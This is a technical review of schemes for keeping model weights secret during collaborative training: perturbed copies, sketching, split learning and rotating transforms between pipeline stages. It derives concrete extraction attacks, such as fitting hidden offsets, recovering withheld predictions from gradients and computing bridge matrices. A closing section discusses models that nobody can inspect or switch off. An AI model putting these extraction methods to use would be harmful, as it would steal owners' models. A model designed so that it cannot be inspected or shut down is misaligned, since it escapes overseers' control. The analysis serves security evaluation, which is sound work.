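Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by training their classifier with squared error, which reduced accuracy somewhat. On photographs of skin lesions divided among five clients, unprotected training reached 64.93% accuracy with cross-entropy and 61.68% with squared error, and the perturbed version reached 61.74%. In the revised paper, Yang and colleagues report that they trained all their classifiers with cross-entropy, although their proof still covers only squared error. The scripts in their code repository do not resolve this discrepancy. For the skin images, the repository has separate unprotected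 baselines for the two losses but only one script for the perturbed method. Anyone who wants to use the method with cross-entropy should first compare the recovered gradients with the true ones.

A second condition is that the client computes only one gradient per round. In ordinary federated learning, clients often take many steps on their own data before reporting back, which saves communication. Here, a client that takes a step on its own trains the wrong function. In the example, the client sees an output of 1.3 and a target of 1, so it lowers the output. If it takes one step on the copy with a learning rate of 0.01, and the server then removes the scalings and the offset from the weights, the real network's output falls from 0.5 to 0.363. An ordinary step would have raised it to 0.641.

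This restriction can create a lot of traffic. Feng and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the data in batches of 32. If ten clients split the study's 8,000 skin images evenly, each client has 25 batches per pass and must exchange data with the server 5,000 times. Clients that reported once per pass would need only 200 exchanges, and each upload would be a third as large.

Hidden scaling also depends on the network's architecture. It relies on ReLU and works with max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring activations, as long as those activations all have the same scaling factor. Many image networks have connections that skip layers. If the network adds the skipped activations to the later ones, both must have the same scaling. Feng and colleagues place them side by side instead, so each can keep its own. Layers that normalise activations cancel any scaling applied just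 before them, so the server must take these layers into account too. Current language models usually have smooth activation functions and train with cross-entropy, so neither the hidden scaling nor the correction works for them without changes.

Finally, the offset cannot be arbitrarily large, because rounding errors grow with it. With r = 1,000 in the example, the client's gradient for the first hidden weight is 8,007,499.5, and the server must recover −0.5 from it by subtracting numbers of similar size. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 0.5 apart, so the rounding error can be as large as the answer. Yang and colleagues mention rounding errors and call their effect negligible, which is plausible for the moderate values they need.

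### Results on small image classifiers

The experiments date from the method's first years and use networks that are small by present standards. Yang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary federated training and with three other defences that neither clients nor servers can undo. PPDL adds noise to the gradients, SPN perturbs them by an amount that adapts to each element, and DBCL randomly compresses the weights. The table gives the results for ResNet56, a 56-layer image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

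| Method | Accuracy with one client | Membership inference, last layer | Membership inference, second-to-last layer | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 93.18% | 77.31% | 75.17% | 68.41% |
| PPDL | 89.32% | 61.33% | 60.59% | 49.62% |
| SPN | 89.72% | 63.95% | 61.72% | 52.15% |
| DBCL | 92.05% | 66.44% | 52.71% | 58.34% |
| Perturbed copy | 93.20% | 50.24% | 50.13% | 10.63% |

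The perturbed copy also matched unprotected training with more clients. With ten, it reached 92.35%, against 92.32% for unprotected training. Exact gradients should produce such close agreement, but comparing the gradients themselves would be stronger evidence, since training often tolerates small errors. Results were also close on a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign records, where the loss was squared error and the proof applies. A seven-layer network with ten clients had an error of 0.102 with the perturbed copy and 0.113 without it.

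In the membership inference test, the attacker knew half of the training set and some records outside it. It trained a second network to tell members from non-members by the outputs of the model's layers. Half of the records in each batch were members. The reconstruction attack used an image-generating network to search for pictures that the classifier would assign to a chosen class. Its success rate is the share of these pictures that the attacked model put in the right class. Reconstructions from the perturbed copy were also far from the real photographs; their average distance to the nearest training image was 1,866, compared with 365 for the unprotected model.

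The attackers in these results used the copy's outputs as they were, and Yang and colleagues describe no step in which the attacker first tries to estimate the offset. The column for the second-to-last layer suggests that this affected the results. The hidden layers have no offset, and their activations in the copy are the true ones multiplied by positive constants that stay the same throughout the round. A network that reads these activations can undo the constants by adjusting its first layer of weights, so the copy's activations contain everything about membership that the true ones do. The attack probably fell from 75% to 50% because the attacking network failed to adjust for the new scaling, perhaps after seeing one set of constants in training and another in the test.

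### What the secrecy proof establishes

Feng and colleagues argue that the weights are safe because any copy a client receives could have come from infinitely many combinations of true weights and random numbers, and the client cannot tell which is right. This remains true if clients pool what they know, since they all receive the same copy.

The argument holds for the exact weights, but most of the alternatives it counts are rescaled versions of the same model. Only the offsets hide the function the model computes, and a client that knows them can subtract rα from every output and use the copy as a working model. A ten-class classifier has at most ten secret numbers γ, or one in the first version of the method.

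Feng and colleagues also prove that a client cannot tell which of two outputs is really larger, because for any pair of distorted outputs, some values of γ would make the first larger and others the second. The proof covers one record at a time, but in a real round the same γ applies to every record, and the client has the labels for its own records. A reasonably good model should give outputs close to those labels, which makes some values of γ far more plausible than others.

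This opens the way to an attack by regression. The attack is a deduction from the published equations, not a reported experiment. Since ŷ = y + rα, a client that assumes the true output is close to the target can plot ŷ − t against α and fit a line through the origin. The slope is an estimate of the offset:

r̂ = Σ α(ŷ − t) / Σ α²

Suppose the client in the example has the four records below. It can see every column except the true output.

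| Input | Target | True output | α | Copy's output | Output after subtracting r̂α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| (3, 1) | 4.2 | 4 | 14 | 5.4 | 4.12 |
| (2, 0) | 2.7 | 3 | 8 | 3.8 | 3.07 |
| (4, 2) | 5.1 | 5 | 20 | 7 | 5.18 |

The sums are 66 and 724, so r̂ is about 0.091, compared with the true offset of 0.1. Four records are enough to remove 91% of the distortion. An offset of 0.3 would fit the copy's weights equally well, but the true outputs would then be −1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1, which are far from the targets.

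The estimate is worse if the model's own errors rise or fall with α. It is useless at the start of training, when the outputs have little to do with the targets, but there is also little worth stealing then. With a classifier, the client would choose the values of γ that make the corrected outputs best fit its labels, fitting at most ten numbers to perhaps thousands of records. Colluding clients can get a better estimate by pooling their records.

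A client may not even need labels, because the server draws new random numbers each round while the model itself changes only a little. Suppose that in the next round the scalings are 3 and 1 and the offset is −0.2. For the input (1, 2), α is now 4.5 and the copy's output is −0.4. For the input (3, 1), they are 11 and 1.8. If the model has hardly changed, the corrected outputs of the two copies must agree:

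1.3 − 8r = −0.4 − 4.5r′

5.4 − 14r = 1.8 − 11r′

The only solution is r = 0.1 and r′ = −0.2, so the client learns both offsets. In practice, it would use many inputs and allow for the small change in the model. The new scalings help the attacker, although they look like an extra precaution. If the scalings stayed the same, α would hardly change between rounds, and the client could learn only the difference between the two offsets.

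The designer could add more secrets, such as a separate offset for every weight in the last layer. But each secret would add another array as large as the model to every upload, and a client with enough records could still estimate the secrets. *Fairness and Privacy-Preserving in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, says that perturbation methods leave accuracy intact but "are still susceptible to probabilistic privacy attacks". Fitting the offsets to labelled data is such an attack, since the client is looking for the most likely secret.

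Feng and colleagues' scheme protects the function only during training. Afterwards, the server sends every client a final copy to use, with the hidden scalings but without the offsets. This copy predicts correctly, so each client then has the finished function. It also gives the same last-layer outputs as an unprotected model, so for attacks on the finished model, the 77.31% success rate of membership inference is a better guide than the 50.24%. To avoid this, the owner would have to keep the final copy and answer the clients' queries itself.

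### What successive copies reveal about other clients

Hidden scaling also conceals little of the difference between two successive models, and a client can use that difference to compute the other clients' combined gradient. This again follows from the equations, and the example is enough to show it.

After an ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.01, the incoming weights of the first hidden unit change from [1, 0] to [1.01, 0.02]. If they are scaled by 2 in the first round and 3 in the second, the client sees [2, 0] and then [3.03, 0.06]. Most of the change in size comes from the scaling, so the client learns little from it. But the ratio of the second weight to the first rises from 0 to 0.0198 in the copies, as it does in the real network. For a first-layer unit with the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, the scaling hides one number and leaves 783 ratios visible.

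Suppose there are only two clients and the server applies plain gradient descent. Once the curious client has estimated the offset, it can compute its own true gradient in the copy's units and subtract its share from the change it has observed. This leaves most of the other client's gradient, from which it can try to reconstruct records. Yang and colleagues tested an attack that reconstructs images from gradients, using five clients and the CIFAR-100 photographs. They found the results as unrecognisable as those from PPDL at its highest noise level, but they again describe no attempt to remove the perturbation first.

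More clients make the attack harder because the remaining gradient is a mixture. Using an optimizer such as Adam on the server also makes it harder, because the weight change is then no longer proportional to the gradient. Neither replaces a secrecy argument that accounts for successive rounds.

### Matrix sketching

The server can also perturb the model and accept some error instead of correcting it. *Matrix Sketching for Secure Collaborative Machine Learning* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) proposed this in a defence called double-blind collaborative learning (DBCL in the table above). The server multiplies each weight matrix W by a random matrix S, which usually makes the weight matrix smaller, and draws a new S after every iteration. The client multiplies the layer's input h by Sᵀ, so the layer outputs W S Sᵀ h instead of W h. S is chosen so that S Sᵀ equals the identity matrix on average, which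 makes the layer's output correct on average too.

The last layer of the small network, with W = [2, −1] and h = (1, 1.5), is the most extreme case of this effect. Let S consist of two random signs. If the signs are equal, the layer's output is 2.5, and if they differ, it is −1.5. The average is the true output, 0.5, although neither output is close to it. Real sketches keep many more numbers per layer and have smaller errors.

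The gradients are wrong even on average. In the example, mapping the gradient back to the original weights gives [3.75, 3.75] for equal signs and [1.25, −1.25] for different signs. The average is [2.5, 1.25], while the true gradient is [−0.5, −0.75]. The difference, [3, 2], is the gradient of a penalty on the noise, because training with squared error also pushes the weights towards values for which the sketch causes less error. Zhang and Wang compare their method to dropout, which switches off random units during training to make a network more robust and also adds this kind of noise. They therefore expect no loss of accuracy, and they report none in their experiments.

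Yang and colleagues found that sketching reduced accuracy, although they were testing a competitor's method. With one client, sketching reached 92.05% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.18% for unprotected training, and 67.83% on the skin lesions, compared with 72.79%. The gap was much smaller with ten clients, at 92.03% against 92.32% on CIFAR-10 and 70.95% against 71.10% on the skin lesions. Sketching does not give correct gradient flow in the sense used here, but the loss of accuracy may be small for some tasks. It also does not depend on ReLU or squared error, because the server does not try to remove the noise.

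Drawing a new sketch each time has a similar weakness to the changing offsets. The client needs S to compress its inputs, so it can compute W S Sᵀ. This is [1, 1] for equal signs and [3, −3] for different signs. Their average is [2, −1], the true weights. In a real run, the weights would change slowly as the client received random sketches of them, so averaging would give it only an approximation, which would improve with more rounds and worsen the faster the model learned. Yang and colleagues attacked each model separately, so their figures for DBCL do not cover this kind of averaging.

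### Keeping each client's gradient from the server

The perturbed copy is meant to stop clients from learning about one another, but it does not protect them from the server. After the correction, the server has each client's true gradient, along with σ and β. Feng and colleagues argue that recovering records from these extra arrays is as difficult as recovering them from gradients. However, the arrays can make recovery easier when a batch contains only one record.

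In the small example, the server can work out the direction of the input from ordinary gradients, but not its size. Doubling the input and halving the error would give the same gradients, and the server does not know the target. The extra arrays let it recover the size as well. For the output layer, σ is α times the hidden activations, so its entries add up to α². Here 16 + 48 = 64, so α is 8. Each row of β for the hidden layer is α times the input, or [8, 16], so the input is (1, 2). Averaging over a large batch mixes the records together and makes individual inputs much harder to recover.

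The usual remedy is secure aggregation, which gives the server the sum of the clients' uploads but no individual upload. It works well with the perturbed copy because the recovery formula only adds terms and multiplies them by numbers that are the same for all clients, so the server can add the uploads and then correct the total once. The server must send all clients the same copy in a given round, because it could not separate differently scaled gradients after adding them.

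In a simple version, the clients agree before each round on one array of random numbers per client, chosen so that the arrays add up to zero, and keep them from the server. Each client multiplies its gradient, σ and β by its share of the data, then adds its random array, or mask, to the gradient. Suppose one client's weighted output-layer gradient is [0.3, 0.9] and its mask is [5, −2], while the other's are [0.2, −0.4] and [−5, 2]. The server receives [5.3, −1.1] and [−4.8, 1.6]. It can learn little from either array alone, but their sum is [0.5, 0.5], the correct total. The clients mask σ and β in the same way with new random numbers, and the server applies the formula to the three totals.

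Feng and colleagues suggested masks of this kind as a later improvement, but in their sketch each client adds a single random number to everything it sends. That would not work because β is always zero for the last layer, so the server would see the client's secret number there and could subtract it from the rest. Every entry needs its own random number, and the clients need new ones each round.

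Masks also fail to cancel if a client loses its connection after the others have sent their uploads. Full secure-aggregation protocols give the other clients pieces of the missing client's secret so that they can reconstruct its mask. This adds messages to every round, and the perturbed copy already requires a round for every gradient. A few hospitals with good connections can handle that more easily than thousands of phones. Masking also cannot protect a client's upload if the server colludes with all the other clients, because they can subtract their own uploads from the total.

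Secure aggregation does not stop attacks by clients, who still receive a complete copy of the model every round and can still fit its offsets and compare it with the previous copy. *PEFed* (Guan, Bao and colleagues, 2025) also combines a removable perturbation with encryption that does not depend on a single central party, to defend against inference by both the clients and the server. The encryption and the perturbation in such a design need separate tests, because the encryption determines what the server can learn about a client, while the number of secret offsets and how the server changes them between rounds determine what a client can learn about the model.

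## Splitting the model so that no participant holds all of it

A client with a perturbed copy has every layer of the model and may need only a handful of secret numbers to make that copy work. An owner can instead split the model, giving each participant some of the layers and keeping the others elsewhere. The gradients stay exact without correction because the parties together run the ordinary forward and backward pass, exchanging activations and gradients at the cuts. Secrecy depends on what a participant can infer about the missing layers from these exchanges, and on whether it can obtain those layers later by rejoining at a different position in the model.

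### One cut between client and server

In split learning, a client holds the first layers of a network and the server holds the rest. The client runs its records through its layers and sends the activations to the server with the labels. The server finishes the forward pass, computes the loss, updates its layers and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which the client needs to update its layers. In split federated learning, the server regularly averages the layers of many clients and sends the result back to all of them. No client receives the server's layers, and the server can withhold its predictions.

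Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, attacked such a system from a client's position. Their target was VGG-11, an eleven-layer image classifier with 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker has the client's layers and trains a replacement for the server's layers, whose architecture it knows. Li and colleagues tried five ways of doing this.

Three of the five attacks need no training records. In the first, the client starts from random noise, uses the returned gradients to turn it into inputs that give a low loss for a chosen label, and trains the replacement on those inputs. In the second, it trains a generator network to produce such inputs. In the third, it sends images from a related dataset, here CIFAR-100, and trains the replacement to return the same gradients as the server. In the other two attacks, the client has some of the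 real training records. It can train the replacement on them in the ordinary way, without the server's gradients, or it can also use gradients to derive hints about the wrong labels and add these to the training.

The table shows the accuracy of the stolen model. In the first three columns, the clients fine-tune a finished model whose server layers hardly change. If the attacker has any records in these columns, it has 1,000. In the last column, ten clients train a model from scratch with 5,000 records each.

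| Attack | 2 server layers | 5 server layers | 8 server layers | 5 server layers, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs made from noise | 91.64% | 83.46% | 35.48% | 35.58% |
| Generator network | 91.86% | 84.93% | 18.82% | 40.03% |
| Gradient matching | 92.02% | 80.28% | 12.45% | 12.13% |
| Own records, no gradients | 92.05% | 90.82% | 70.28% | 89.86% |
| Own records and gradients | 91.99% | 90.48% | 71.32% | 87.02% |
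| Own records, without the client's layers | 49.64% | 49.64% | 49.64% | 72.63% |

The most damaging attack at five layers uses no gradients. The lower layers that every client receives already extract useful features, so an attacker can train a new top for them with 1,000 labelled images. The last row shows the fair baseline, an attacker who trains a model from scratch on the same images. Starting with the client's layers raises the attacker's accuracy from 50% to 91%. The largest leak therefore comes from the layers that the owner deliberately shares, and protecting the gradients would not prevent it.

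Gradients help an attacker most when it has no data, and then only if the server's layers stay fixed. When the model trains from scratch, an input that had a low loss in one epoch may have a high loss later, and gradient matching fails altogether. The attacker's strange inputs also lower the accuracy of the model it wants to steal by 2 to 3 percentage points.

Harder tasks give the owner more protection. With five server layers and 1,000 records, the copy came close to the original on three simple image datasets but fell more than 20 points short on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the copy fell 10 points short even when the server held only two layers.

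Withholding predictions may achieve less than Li and colleagues assume. The formula for the cross-entropy gradient implies a way to recover them, which is a deduction and not one of their five attacks. Let p be the list of probabilities that the server's layers assign to the classes. If the client claims that the label is c, the server returns

g_c = Jᵀ(p − e_c)

where J holds the rates at which the network's raw outputs change with the activations, and e_c has a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. Now suppose the client sends the same activations once with every possible label. J and p are the same each time, so

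Σ_c p_c g_c = Jᵀ(p − p) = 0

The probabilities are therefore the weights that make the returned gradients sum to zero. With two classes, for example, the server might return [−0.2, 0.4] for the first label and [0.8, −1.6] for the second. The second gradient is −4 times the first, so the model gives the first class four times the probability of the second, and p is (0.8, 0.2). With ten classes, the client needs ten gradients, and it can request them in a single batch so that the server's parameters do not change between them. Recovering the predictions matters because Li and colleagues found that older attacks, which use predictions, copied the model very accurately even when the server held many layers. To keep its predictions secret, the server must reject repeated or nearly repeated activations, or get the labels from someone who does not choose the activations.

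The simplest defence is to leave the client fewer layers, but this exposes the client's records. Activations from the first layers still resemble the input, and the server can train a network to turn them back into images. Li and colleagues found that each layer moved to the server made the model harder to steal but the images easier to reconstruct. They also tried penalising large weights in the client's layers during training, so that these layers learn less that is useful elsewhere. The mildest penalty lowered the original model's accuracy to 90.43% and made the theft less successful.

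A model can also be split across its width. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. In *PC-MoE* (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025), eight parties fine-tuned such a model together. Each party had its own copy of the shared parts and an eighth of the experts, which never left its machine. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, the jointly trained models averaged 46.25%, compared with 47.50% for one model trained on everybody's data and 39.06% for parties that trained alone. Each party needed about a third of the usual memory. An attack that tried to reconstruct training text from the gradients a party could see recovered less than 8% of the single words and no pairs of adjacent words. The experiment tested the privacy of the data, so it does not show how well an expert is protected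 from another party that repeatedly sends it chosen activations and studies the results.

### Making stages from different dates incompatible

Each volunteer in a pipeline of ten or thirty stages holds too little of the model to use alone. But a Sybil attacker, who keeps rejoining under new names, can collect the stages one by one. At NeurIPS 2025, Long and colleagues proposed repeatedly changing the weights so that neighbouring stages copied at different times do not work together, although the pipeline as a whole still computes the same function.

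Suppose the last weight matrix of one stage is V and the first weight matrix of the next is U. At regular intervals, the holder of the first stage draws a random invertible matrix T, called the transform, and sends it to the holder of the next stage. The first holder replaces V with VT, and the second replaces U with T⁻¹U. Both are then supposed to delete T. Because VT · T⁻¹U = VU, nothing changes in the rest of the network.

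Take V = [1, 2] and let U be a column with the entries 3 and 1, so that VU = 5. The transform is a rotation:

T = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]]

The new weights are VT = [2.2, 0.4] and T⁻¹U with entries 2.6 and −1.8. Their product is 2.2 × 2.6 − 0.4 × 1.8 = 5, as before. An attacker who combines the old V with the new U gets 2.6 − 3.6 = −1.

To join an old stage to a newer neighbour, the attacker needs the product of all the transforms drawn in between, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. Participants learn the latest transform when they apply it, so they can bridge one step. New participants must therefore wait two steps before they get a stage.

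Two features of current language models complicate the procedure. The first is normalisation. RMSNorm, the usual kind, divides each token's activations by their root-mean-square size and then multiplies each feature by a learned number. A transform that stretches the activations would change their size and make the division wrong. Long and colleagues therefore add a matrix Q, used only to compute the size, which the layer takes from xQ instead of x. Whenever the activations are multiplied by T, the participant replaces Q with T⁻¹Q, so that xT · T⁻¹Q = xQ. The learned numbers are multiplied into the next weight matrix. If T is a pure rotation, Q is unnecessary because the size doesn't change.

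The second is the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. The input arrives multiplied by the transform of the boundary before the stage, but the sum must leave multiplied by the transform of the boundary after it. The skipped activations, which would normally pass through unchanged, must therefore be multiplied by a separate matrix, equal to the incoming transform's inverse times the outgoing transform.

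This extra matrix helps the defender. In a stage without skip connections, the first weights depend only on the boundary behind and the last weights only on the boundary ahead. An attacker can therefore combine the first half of a stage from one date with the second half from another, and only has to match neighbouring stages in pairs. Long and colleagues call this partial incompatibility. A skip connection ties the stage to both boundaries, which they call full incompatibility. They reason that the attacker must then collect all the stages within three consecutive steps to be able to convert each one to the middle date.

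### The odds of collecting every stage

The letters S, R and p stand for the stages, replicas and attacker's share, as in the earlier formula for Sybil attacks, and T is now the number of transform steps. The pipeline again assigns places at random in every step. The probability of holding a given stage at some point in three consecutive steps is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R)

From this, Long and colleagues derive the attacker's chance of success in the two cases:

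partial incompatibility: [1 − (1 − q²)^(T−2)]^(S−1)

full incompatibility: 1 − (1 − q^S)^(T−2)

For 32 stages with 8 replicas each, an attacker with one computer in a thousand, and 10,000 steps, q is about 0.0237. The results are:

| Protection | Chance of collecting a usable model |
|---|---|
| No transforms | Practically 1 |
| Partial incompatibility | 0.89 |
| Full incompatibility | 10⁻⁴⁸ |

Long and colleagues also give simpler approximations, but these hold only when the probabilities are small. In this case, the approximation for partial incompatibility would give a probability far above 1.

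The last figure is so small because the attacker needs 32 unlikely events to happen at about the same time. It rises steeply with the attacker's share, to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a share of 1% and to 15% for a share of 5%. It also rises as the number of stages falls. A pipeline of seven stages with the same replicas and number of steps would give an attacker with a 1% share a 19% chance. Adding replicas makes the run faster and more robust but also gives the attacker more places to copy each stage from.

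In practice, the operator wouldn't reassign everyone at each step. Long and colleagues recommend keeping participants in their assigned stage and giving vacancies to those who have waited longest. An attacker would then have to withdraw several machines at once and hope they return to the right places in time. Whether the attack works depends on the length of the queue, which the formulas do not include.

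### Why the method needs Muon and rotations

Since each participant in a pipeline updates its own stage, an optimizer step on the transformed weights must give the same result as an ordinary step followed by the transform. For example, if a layer has weights W = [1, 2] and gradient G = [0.3, 0.1], and T is the rotation from above, the participant holds WT = [2.2, 0.4] and computes the gradient GT = [0.26, −0.18]. The table compares three optimizers.

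| Optimizer | Ordinary step, then transform | Step on the transformed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, η = 1 | [1.94, 0.58] | [1.94, 0.58] |
| Sign of the gradient, η = 0.1 | [2.06, 0.42] | [2.1, 0.5] |
| Muon, η = 0.1 | [2.118, 0.457] | [2.118, 0.457] |

Plain gradient descent passes. The second row represents Adam, whose first step moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. The original gradient has signs (+, +) and the rotated one has signs (+, −), and no later rotation corrects the difference. A separate problem is that a participant cannot convert Adam's running average of squared gradients to the new weights.

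Muon is a newer optimizer that treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and not as a list of separate numbers. It keeps a running average M of the gradients, like momentum. Every matrix can be written as M = AΣBᵀ, where A and B contain perpendicular directions and Σ says how strongly M acts along each of them. Muon sets all these strengths to 1 and moves the weights by −ηABᵀ. Rotating M to MT only changes B, so the step rotates along with it. For the single row in the example, this amounts to dividing the gradient by its length. (Muon uses a fast approximation to this operation in practice.)

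The argument holds only if T is an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or a reflection. A transform that stretches the weights distorts even a plain step, just as rescaling did in the small network of the first section. The participant could correct the gradient if it kept the product of all past transforms, but it could also use that product to undo them.

Long and colleagues tested this by training three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens of web text. GPT-2 is an older language model, so they updated it with RMSNorm and other current components. They applied a new transform every half a million tokens, about 3,800 in all. Besides orthogonal matrices, they tried some that also stretch or shrink the activations by a factor of up to e^ε. The table gives the final loss on held-out text.

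| Transform | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Orthogonal | 3.27 | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| ε = 0.01 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3.66 | 3.74 | 4.48 |
| ε = 0.5 | 5.09 | 5.01 | 5.13 |

As the theory predicts, orthogonal transforms make no visible difference to the loss curves throughout training. But stretching by just 10% ruins the largest model.

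The overhead is low. When Long and colleagues applied a transform every 100 training steps, training took 1.6% longer and used less than 1% more memory. For a finished model in service, they report a 3% delay when transforming a version of Llama with about a billion weights every 30 seconds. They also say that a transform step takes about 0.05 seconds, which is 0.17% of 30 seconds. The two figures agree if 0.05 seconds is the time for one layer, because a single machine that handles the model's 16 layers one after another would need 0.8 seconds, or 2.7%. Participants on separate machines could work at the same time, so the delay in a real pipeline might be nearer 0.17%, plus the time to send the matrices. Each matrix is half the size of one batch of activations, and together they add about 0.1% to the traffic. The extra matrices for normalisation and skip connections take up about 10% more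 graphics memory, and a served model also needs a high-precision copy of the weights on disk to keep rounding errors from building up.

### Repairing a stitched model by training

An attacker who has collected every stage, but at different dates, can still join them and train the result until it works. Long and colleagues tried this with Llama. They treated every layer as a stage, scrambled every boundary, and fine-tuned the joined model on web text. They did this with Meta's released weights and again with weights they had trained themselves.

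At first the stitched models were no better than random ones, with a perplexity above 60,000. They needed at least 60% of the compute required to train from scratch to reach a perplexity of 20, close to the original model's value of about 19, and about 80% to reach 17. The lowest excludability ratio in the earlier discussion, 0.6, comes from the 60% figure. The rise from 60% to 80% is encouraging for the defender because it suggests that stolen weights save a smaller share of the compute the better the copy has to be.

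But scrambling all the boundaries makes the repair as hard as possible. A real pipeline usually puts several layers in each stage, and the layers within a stage already fit together. Long and colleagues found that the best learning rate was close to the usual one for fine-tuning when only a few boundaries were inconsistent, and close to the one for training from scratch when many were. They report how much training the repair took only for the case with many inconsistent boundaries. With six boundaries, the repair should take less than the 60% figure, but the designer would need to measure it.

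The attack also let training change all the weights, even though the attacker knows that each mismatch is a single orthogonal matrix. An attacker could instead freeze the stolen stages, insert one adjustable matrix at each boundary and train only those matrices. For a model with 2,048 features per token, each matrix has about 4.2 million entries, and only about half of them can vary independently if the matrix is orthogonal. The compute required is unknown until someone tries it, but this is the first attack that a tester should add.

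### Computing the bridge instead

Participants also see activations. If the same text passes through the pipeline at two dates, the activations at a boundary change from X to X′ = XB, where B is the bridge matrix. An attacker who has recorded both can solve for B if X has as many independent rows as features. The attacker could then fit all the stages together using almost no compute.

Long and colleagues consider this impractical because inputs drawn at random from a huge dataset rarely repeat. But an attacker who also holds an earlier stage could send the same false activations both times. Long and colleagues propose to detect this attack by comparing each participant's activations with those from earlier steps and from other replicas.

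There are at least three ways around these defences, all deduced from the published equations. Long and colleagues' experiments did not test any of them.

To begin with, the attacker may not need identical inputs. Different samples of web text have nearly the same statistics, and a rotation changes those statistics in a predictable way. Suppose that at the first date the two activations at a boundary have averages of [1, 0.5], variances of 4 and 1, and no correlation. After the rotation T, the averages are [1, −0.5] and the covariance matrix is

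[[2.08, −1.44], [−1.44, 2.92]]

The attacker computes this matrix's directions of greatest and least variance, which are ±[0.6, −0.8], with a variance of 4, and ±[0.8, 0.6], with a variance of 1. These are the rows of T except for their signs. The attacker gets the signs from the averages, since the new averages must have components of 1 and 0.5 along the two rows. With thousands of features, many variances lie close together, and the attacker could not tell the corresponding directions apart. The model also changes between the dates during training. The estimate would therefore be rough, but it might still be a far better start for fine-tuning than an arbitrary rotation. The proposed check would not detect the attack, because the attacker sends only correct activations.

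An attacker who holds the same stage at two dates can also find the bridge from the weights alone. Suppose the stage's first weights are [[1, 0], [2, 1]] at one date and [[2.2, 0.8], [0.4, 0.6]] at the other. Multiplying the first matrix by the inverse of the second gives [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]], which is T. The same comparison works at the stage's other boundary. This undermines the argument for full incompatibility once the model is finished and its weights no longer change. The attacker can hold stages 1 and 2 together in one week and stages 2 and 3 together in another, then use its two copies of stage 2 to convert one date to the other. It only has to match neighbours in pairs, as under partial incompatibility, so its chance in the example above is about 0.89 rather than 10⁻⁴⁸. During training, the attacker would look for the rotation that brings the two copies closest together, which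 works less well the more the weights have changed.

Finally, an insider can get around the transforms by staying in one stage and recording them. A participant in stage 2 receives every transform used at the boundary with stage 1 and draws every transform used at the boundary with stage 3. It is supposed to delete them, but nobody can verify that it does. In a pipeline of 32 stages, insiders who stayed in all the even-numbered stages would together see every transform at all 31 boundaries. They could then fill in the odd-numbered stages from copies made at any date, so the odds for those stages would be the same as without transforms. In training, old copies would still be out of date, though less so towards the end.

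This takes 16 of the 256 places, or about 6%, which is more than the very small share that Long and colleagues assume their attacker controls but well short of a majority. They advise keeping participants in the same stage to stop attackers from moving between stages, but this helps insiders of this kind. An operator could move participants more often and accept the higher risk from attackers who exploit those moves. It could also run some stages itself, so that outsiders never hold them and cannot copy them.

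Long and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated the pipeline on a single machine and did not test side channels such as timing. They also acknowledge assuming that most participants are honest and that someone verifies the participants' work.

### Public pipelines in 2026

Volunteers and companies already train models in stages over the internet. In *What is Agora?*, Pluralis, the company that developed the transforms, lists three public runs of its own. The 7.5-billion-parameter run mentioned at the start processed 36.6 billion tokens in September 2025. Pluralis-8B processed 531.8 billion in May 2026, and Pluralis-13B, a test of a new system, processed 62.4 billion in September 2026. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early run of a 100-billion-parameter model split into 16 stages, which trained at roughly 65% of the speed of a comparable data centre.

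The most detailed account is *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the training of Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Such turnover is normal for volunteers and would make a Sybil attacker hard to spot. The run used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so it did not test the transforms in combination with Muon. *Agora* cites the transforms as the way to make weights impossible to extract.

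The run also had more conventional barriers. A central service admitted participants, checked that they ran an unmodified program, and assigned their stages. Pluralis kept the first and last of the seven stages on its own machines, so even a contributor who copied all five middle stages would have lacked the layers that take in the tokens and predict the next one. That contributor could still freeze the copied stages and train new first and last stages, much as the clients in Li and colleagues' experiment trained new tops.

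Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This is true of contributors, but the operator, Pluralis, could assemble the model because it ran machines in every stage and saved regular checkpoints of the stages to cloud storage. Pluralis's snapshot of the run's public dashboard attributes 92% of the computing power to the company and 8% to contributors. Someone who joins such a run to own a share of the model is therefore trusting the operator, with or without transforms between the stages.

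Pluralis-8B also compressed the activations at each boundary about a hundredfold by confining them to roughly 51 of 5,120 directions. Slow home connections make this compression necessary. If an operator combined it with transforms, an attacker's bridge might have to be accurate only along those few directions, which would make the bridge easier to estimate, so the combination needs its own secrecy test.

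### A model that nobody can inspect or switch off

If the transforms work as intended, the whole model never exists in one place. Long and colleagues acknowledge the problems this creates in their statement on the work's wider impact. Safety researchers could not examine the weights, for instance to check whether an internal activation correlates with harmful behaviour. Nobody could disable the model by altering its weights, a difficulty Long has called the "No-Off Problem". People who want to offer a harmful or unregulated service might choose this form of hosting because the authorities could neither take the model down nor analyse it afterwards.

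They reply that a varied group of participants should jointly monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules for its use, and keep publishing measurements so that outsiders can check its safety. Pluralis' *A Third Path* argues more generally that, under this approach, people with a good idea but no money could attract enough computing power to train a leading model, and share the income with those who supplied that power.

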